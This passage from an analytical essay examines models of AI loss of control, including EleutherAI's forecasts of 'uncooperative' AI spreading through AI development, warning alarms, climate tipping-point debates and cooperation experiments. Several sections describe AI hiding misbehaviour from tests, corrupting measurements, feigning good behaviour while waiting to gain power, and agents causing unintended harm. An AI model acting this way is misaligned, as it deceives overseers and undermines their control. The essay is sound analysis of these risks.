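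In the central estimate, the uncooperative share starts at 5% and eventually settles at about 25%. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk. Different starting shares lead to the same level, so 25% behaves like an attractor. But the share takes several years to get there, so researchers couldn't measure fluctuations around a resting level until then.

The simplest warning sign is observed misbehaviour being higher than it is today when AI contributes as much to AI development as people do, which EleutherAI expects in about a year. In its simulations, 35% of all cases end well. That share is 60% if observed misbehaviour hasn't risen by then and 29% if it has.

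By these figures, about two-thirds of the cases that end well would also set off the alarm. An alarm raises the chance of a bad outcome only from 65% to 71%, because most cases set it off. The absence of an alarm is more informative, though 40% of cases without an alarm still end badly.

The signal is clearer after waiting until AI contributes five times as much as people. At that point, 79% of the cases without an alarm end well, compared with 22% of those with one. But that point comes about a year later. Among the cases where the uncooperative share eventually passes 20%, the fastest quarter reach that level within about five months of AI matching people's contribution.

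If uncooperative AI hides its behaviour, the signal gets weaker but usually doesn't disappear, because developing new ways to hide takes time. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* recommends preserving old models and retesting them with newer tools. If each new set of tests finds more misbehaviour in the same old model, the original tests missed a lot. Once new tests stop finding more, researchers have a reasonable estimate of the true rate, but only for a model that may be years old.

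The forecast is weak. It treats all observed misbehaviour as if it reproduced itself in future systems, which EleutherAI says isn't true today. If only a tenth of it did, the uncooperative share would end up at about 1.5% instead of 25%. But a companion post, *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control*, reports that making uncooperative work 3–4% better at reproducing itself leads to complete takeover, and it puts little weight on the predictions for this reason.

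It proposes using a better version of the model to keep AI development in a safe range. In the green zone, risk is low and measurements are reliable. In the orange zone, risk and reliability are still acceptable, but developers have to act. Accuracy is not guaranteed in the red zone, where uncooperative AI may be strong enough to corrupt the measurements. The orange zone therefore has to be wide enough to allow for delays in measuring and responding.

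The most difficult case is an AI that behaves well almost all the time while waiting for a rare chance to gain power. The post argues that such systems couldn't sabotage much monitoring research while they remain a small minority, and that people would probably discover how they spread, but it acknowledges that this argument isn't conclusive.

### What would a false alarm cost?

The harm from a false alarm depends on the response. Retesting an old model or adding reviewers for a month takes few resources. EleutherAI also suggests using older, better-understood AI to build new systems, which would give up some speed for more time to respond. Pausing AI development would be far more disruptive, and if the alarm were false, it would needlessly delay the benefits of AI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues leave specific responses to later publications, so the harm from a false alarm at each of their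 levels is still unclear.

Tests can also wrongly flag good behaviour. A commenter on the companion post points out that if newer tests catch more misbehaviour but also flag more harmless actions, a rising number of flags doesn't show that AI is getting worse. EleutherAI's model can't estimate the effect of these errors, because it assumes that cooperative work is never corrected by mistake.

Even with perfect tests, an alarm that raises the estimated chance of a bad outcome from 65% to 71% should rarely change the decision about whether to pause. Anyone who accepts those numbers and thinks a pause would work probably has enough reason to want one before the alarm goes off.

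## What do these models justify, and when are they only metaphors?

None of the models described so far gives a reliable date or probability for a loss of control. They can still be useful, because people use models in four ways, and forecasting is the most demanding.

### One equation, four uses

In the feedback equation for AI research, L stands for the returns to research labour and B for the rate at which ideas get harder to find.

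Someone who says that AI progress will "snowball" is using this equation as a metaphor, probably without having seen it. A metaphor can explain what a person is worried about and suggest what to look for, but it isn't evidence that anything will happen.

The equation can also show that acceleration is possible even when ideas keep getting harder to find, since its solution accelerates whenever L is greater than B. It doesn't establish how likely L is to exceed B. The model of skill and delegation, with its claimed threshold at 0.85, likewise shows that an outcome is possible without establishing how likely it is.

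If researchers can measure L and B separately, the equation describes a mechanism. They can then draw conditional conclusions, for example that progress will accelerate if AI does all the research and chips don't run short. They can also work out which changes would matter; a larger research budget, for example, doesn't move the threshold.

A calibrated forecast requires much more. Someone has to estimate every parameter, predict results not used in the estimates, and check how often such predictions come true. The calculation that full automation would make progress ten times faster within 17 months doesn't meet this standard, because nobody has observed full automation and some of the uncertainty intervals for r include values below 1. Von Foerster's population equation showed that a close fit to past data isn't enough.

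### The argument over climate tipping points

Climate scientists have argued about loose uses of "tipping point" for about twenty years. In *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2025), Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues object that researchers now apply the term to things as different as ocean currents, electric cars and food waste. Kopp had already called for clearer definitions in a 2016 review.

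Kopp and colleagues object mainly that the term "tipping point" bundles three properties: abruptness, irreversibility and self-amplifying feedback. The loss of an ice sheet is irreversible and amplifies itself, but it isn't abrupt on a human timescale. The loss of Arctic summer sea ice seems to be neither irreversible nor self-amplifying, yet reviews of tipping points often include it. They recommend naming each property separately.

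They also object to the word "point". One review put the threshold for the collapse of the Atlantic's overturning circulation anywhere between 1.4°C and 8.0°C of warming. In some climate models, the circulation collapses in some runs and survives in others with identical emissions. Random variation (noise) seems to trigger the collapse, so there may be no single temperature at which it becomes certain.

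People often mistake the political target of 1.5°C for a physical threshold. Kopp and colleagues worry that some will give up once the world passes it, while others will stop trusting scientists if nothing dramatic happens. The same could happen with AI if people treat "human-level AI" as the moment when control disappears.

Kopp and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence about how the phrase "tipping point" affects people. In one experiment, people who read about climate tipping points felt about as able to act on climate change as people who read about gradual change. Kopp told Grist that the emphasis on tipping points might have made sense 20 years ago, when the effects of climate change were less obvious.

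Ecologists have a similar dispute about data. In 2020 Helmut Hillebrand and colleagues combined 36 meta-analyses, with more than 4,600 measured effects of pressures such as warming and fertiliser on ecosystems. If ecosystems were jumping between two states, the outcomes would fall into two separate groups, but they did not do so in any of the 36. Only three showed a pattern consistent with a new kind of response above a threshold. In idw's *Are tipping points suitable concepts for developing environmental policies?* (2020), a press release about the study, Hillebrand warns that people who wait for clear tipping points may overlook small changes that add up.

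Researchers who study tipping points replied that there is extensive evidence of thresholds in individual ecosystems, and that pooling many ecosystems can hide them. Suppose 100 lakes all collapse suddenly, but each at a different level of pollution from 1 to 100. The share of collapsed lakes then rises by one percentage point at each level, so a graph of the pooled data is a straight line. Hillebrand's simulations confirmed that even a little noise can also hide real thresholds. Hillebrand's study is therefore weak evidence that thresholds are rare, but strong evidence that managers will usually struggle to locate them.

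National statistics on AI could hide thresholds in the same way. If hospitals, banks and software companies each became unable to work without AI at a different time, the national figures would change smoothly. Researchers would have to follow individual institutions to see the thresholds.

### An audit of "Entropy Collapse"

Four questions help readers work out what a text about AI has established: what quantity changes, what mechanism changes it, what data support the claim, and what would refute it.

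In *Entropy Collapse*, a preprint revised in March 2026, Truong and Truong (2025) claim to have found "a universal failure mode of intelligent systems". They argue that feedback favours whatever is already common until diversity collapses suddenly, irreversibly and without warning.

The changing quantity is clear. It is the set of probabilities P(s) that a system gives to N options, such as the tokens a language model can write. The mechanism is also explicit:

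$$P_{t+1}(s) = (1-\beta)\,\frac{P_t(s)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{s'} P_t(s')^{\alpha}} + \frac{\beta}{N}$$

Here α is the strength of the feedback and β is the share of novelty from outside. If two options have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, an α of 2 changes them to 0.69 and 0.31 before any novelty is added.

Truong and Truong correctly derive a real jump from an even mix of options to one dominated by a single option. When all the options are equally likely, each round multiplies a small disturbance by (1 − β)α, so the even mix becomes unstable when α exceeds 1/(1 − β). In their main example, with 50 options and β = 0.003, this threshold is about 1.003. Once α crosses it, one option ends up with a probability of 82%, and diversity falls from 50 equally likely options to the equivalent of about three.

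However, the same equation contradicts Truong and Truong's claim that collapse comes without warning. As α approaches the threshold, the multiplier approaches 1, so disturbances take longer to fade, an effect called critical slowing down. A disturbance takes about 1 round to halve when α = 0.5, 6 rounds when α = 0.9, 53 when α = 0.99 and 231 when α = 1. Truong and Truong say that critical slowing down occurs only before continuous changes, but the cubic system slows down before the discontinuous jump at its fold.

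The collapse isn't irreversible either. If α falls to exactly 1, the equation becomes

$$P_{t+1}(s) = (1-\beta)\,P_t(s) + \frac{\beta}{N}$$

Every option then moves 0.3% of the way back towards an equal share in each round, whatever its starting point, so recovery is slow but complete. There is some hysteresis, because the collapsed state lasts until α falls to about 1.0013, but this gap is less than 0.2% of α. Truong and Truong report a "hysteresis gap" of 2.73 nats, which measures how different the two states are, not how far α must fall to reverse the collapse.

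They repeatedly trained a tiny two-layer language model on its own output, under 92 conditions with eight random seeds each. The model collapsed, and it had two stable states just below the threshold, so the effect occurs in a trained model as well as in the equation. But the threshold was about 15% higher than predicted. They attribute this gap to the small size of the system, but they fitted their correction for size to the same 15%, so the correction doesn't test the explanation. A direct simulation of the equation, which also had 50 options, came within 0.2% of the prediction, so the number of options can't be the whole reason for the gap.

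The inference from this experiment to real AI is even weaker, because the equation assumes that outside data contain every token equally often, which no human text does. Its "healthy" state is therefore a model that writes tokens at random, and a model that learned a language would count as having lost diversity.

In their application to language models, α is 1/T, where T is the temperature. A lower temperature makes a model favour likely tokens more strongly. They say that the settings in a well-known study of self-training put α 6% to 36% above the threshold. But α is exactly at the threshold when T = 0.9 and β = 0.10, both within the ranges they give.

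The claim of universality also rests on biology and economics. To apply the equation to natural selection, Truong and Truong treat a gene's fixed advantage as a power of its frequency. The two are very different, because a useful gene can spread while still rare, whereas their equation shrinks whatever is rare. For economics, they acknowledge that they chose values that match an existing ranking of countries.

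The equation's application to AI would be easy to refute. According to the equation, a collapsed model should recover if it keeps training on its own output at a temperature of 1 with some varied outside data. If the model doesn't recover, the equation leaves out something important. For now, the equation shows that training a model on its own output could cause a sudden loss of variety. That possibility is worth investigating, but it doesn't establish a general law about intelligent systems.

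### Has AI entered a "loss of control" transition?

Nathan Gardels, the editor-in-chief of the magazine Noema, wrote *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, an essay about the AI scientist Stuart Russell, in the month of the Hugging Face attack. Gardels says Russell thinks AI has now crossed a threshold that scientists have long feared, beyond which a system would be capable enough to achieve its objectives whatever people wanted.

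The quotations from Russell don't support this. He says that transition hasn't happened yet and adds, "These are not sharp transitions". He says we have probably passed an earlier transition, when the time left before a loss of control became shorter than the time needed to learn how to control AI. According to him, most of the people he talks to think we have passed it.

Russell's earlier transition depends on which of two waiting times is shorter, and people could reverse it. Suppose a loss of control is five years away and a solution is eight years away. If AI development halved its speed while safety research kept its pace, the loss of control would be ten years away and the solution would come first. This transition involves no feedback or second stable state.

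This claim is based on the opinions of unnamed people. To make it testable, they would have to say in advance which abilities would let AI escape control and what would count as a solution, then estimate when each would arrive. These estimates would be very uncertain, especially the one for the solution, because nobody knows how to solve the problem.

The headline's claim rests on the Hugging Face attack, which shows that AI agents can cause serious harm that their developer didn't intend. But Hugging Face cut off the agents' access, so this was a temporary loss of control over one group of agents. Supporting the headline would require evidence that people can no longer stop such systems. Without that evidence, "transition" is a metaphor for a real danger rather than a measurement.

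### Complexity favours neither side

A sceptic might reply that society is too complex to predict, so any detailed story about an AI catastrophe is implausible. Each individual story is indeed implausible. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has about an 11% chance of coming true.

But a ten-step story in which everything goes well is just as unlikely. If there were 50 independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 2% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 64%. Nobody knows the real number of routes or their probabilities, and we can't infer them from complexity alone.

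Some people draw the opposite conclusion from complexity. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses language models to extract arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. In one interview, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that keeping AI safe permanently would be like keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a century or more, which nobody has done. This is a good reason to expect bugs, but it is a reason to expect catastrophe only if at least one of those bugs would be both disastrous and impossible to repair in time.

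AI researcher Yann LeCun argues in the same collection that every technological breakthrough has led to countermeasures. His argument has a similar gap, because the countermeasures also have to arrive in time. Both men therefore need evidence about how quickly people find and repair failures in AI systems, and how much damage the failures do before then.

Koçak and colleagues compared optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and found that 82% of the pairs contradicted each other. The speakers rarely disagreed about current facts and differed mostly about causes and forecasts, where a model with measurable parts could help.

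### What changes if a threshold is real?

If harm rises in proportion to the use of AI, people can use slightly too much and then cut back. A threshold makes the same mistake much more harmful, so it strengthens the case for several precautions.

The most obvious precaution these models justify is a safety margin. In the cubic system, a sudden push of 0.45 causes tipping when a = 0.3, but a push of 0.11 is enough when a = 0.38, so a small increase in pressure near the fold removes most of the remaining protection. Uncertainty about where the limit lies can make a margin even more valuable. If the limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 140 and 160, stopping at 130 carries no risk, but if the range widens to between 100 and 200, with the same average, the risk is 30%.

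Acting early also matters more. In the earlier overshoot, returning a to 0 is enough until x crosses the boundary, after which a has to fall about twice as far. A government that waits for proof of tipping may have to take much stronger measures than one that acts on a reasonable suspicion.

If the speed of AI progress can tip institutions, as in the example where oversight was still being built up, slowing AI down is valuable even if it eventually reaches the same level of capability.

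Finally, hysteresis makes it worth paying to keep choices reversible. A hospital might keep enough staff who can read scans without AI, even if they cost more than the software. If staff could relearn the skill within days, the hospital could save the money and retrain them when necessary.

Most of these precautions also reduce gradual harm, so people who recommend them rarely need to prove that a threshold exists. Believing in a threshold can be dangerous if it makes any level below it seem safe, or makes the situation seem hopeless once it is crossed. Kopp and colleagues make this point about climate change, where every fraction of a degree matters.

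### Do people cooperate to avoid a threshold?

Avoiding a threshold often takes cooperation, and whether people cooperate may depend on how precisely they know where it is. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) by having 400 students play a game for real money in groups of ten.

Each player could contribute up to 20 chips. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Each member of the group received €0.05 for every chip contributed, but if the group contributed too few, everyone lost about €15. Players could discuss a target and make non-binding pledges.

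When groups knew they needed 150 chips, 18 out of 20 succeeded. Knowing exactly how much they would lose by failing made no significant difference. When the number of chips needed could be anything from 100 to 200, 16 out of 20 groups contributed so little that they were certain to fail. The other four, which had at least an 80% chance of failing, also failed.

Incentives explain this. If the group is one chip short of a known threshold, a €1 chip saves its buyer €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip lowers the risk by only 1 percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. The chip itself returns another €0.05, so a selfish player has no reason to spend €1 on it, even though buying it benefits the group.

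The same calculation predicts how much uncertainty about the threshold still allows cooperation. If the possible thresholds span w chips, an extra chip is worth 15/w + 0.05 euros, which is at least €1 only if w is no more than about 15.8. So cooperation should be possible with a range of 10 chips but not with a range of 20.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction:

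| Chips needed | Range | Groups certain to avoid the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 |
| 145–155 | 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 140–160 | 20 | 0 of 10 |
| 135–165 | 30 | 0 of 10 |
| 100–200 | 100 | 0 of 10 |

The other six groups still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss when the range was 10, but every group failed when it was 20.

Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether a warning partway through a ten-round game helped groups of six reach a contribution threshold. They compared how many groups contributed at least $120, which was the known threshold in one version and the average of the possible thresholds in the others. When groups knew the threshold, 90% reached this amount, compared with 30% when it could be anywhere from $0 to $240. When a warning after five rounds narrowed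 the range to $108–132, 70% did, but with only ten groups in each version, the improvement wasn't statistically significant. A warning that narrowed the range to $84–156 hardly helped.

Hurlstone and colleagues also note earlier evidence that people cooperate more when a threshold is uncertain than when there is no threshold, so a vague warning may still be better than none.

Students playing for small sums are very different from AI companies and governments, which are fewer, richer and able to hide what they do. But the warning signs available for AI are far less precise than the ones that failed in these games, so it would be unwise to rely on fear of an uncertain tipping point to make rivals cooperate.

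The experiments also help clarify a claim in the Noema essay. Gardels reports Russell's view that the heads of AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would do better by continuing whatever the others did. But Russell also says the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind want to stop if everyone else agrees to. If they mean it, they are in a coordination game, like the groups that knew the threshold. Their main problem would then be making sure everyone else really stops.

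Barrett and Dannenberg suggest changing the incentives directly when a threshold is too uncertain. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, did this by restricting trade with countries that didn't take part. Governments choose when such a penalty applies, so it can be certain even if the location of the natural threshold is unknown.

### Why use simple models at all?

These games are also some of the best evidence that simple models are worth having. Barrett and Dannenberg's model leaves out trust, fairness and almost everything else about people. It wrongly predicted that players would contribute nothing when uncertainty was large, when in fact most still gave something. But it correctly predicted that cooperation would break down at an uncertainty range somewhere between 10 and 20, which few people would have guessed from a general discussion of uncertainty.

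Writing down an equation also makes mistakes easier to find. Anyone can set α to 1 in Truong and Truong's equation and see that the collapse is reversible. The statement that AI has entered a transition can't be checked this way, because it doesn't specify what should happen next.

A more detailed model would be more realistic, but someone has to measure a value for each added part. Extra detail wouldn't make EleutherAI's forecast reliable, for example, as long as its result depends on a number that nobody can measure to within a few percent.
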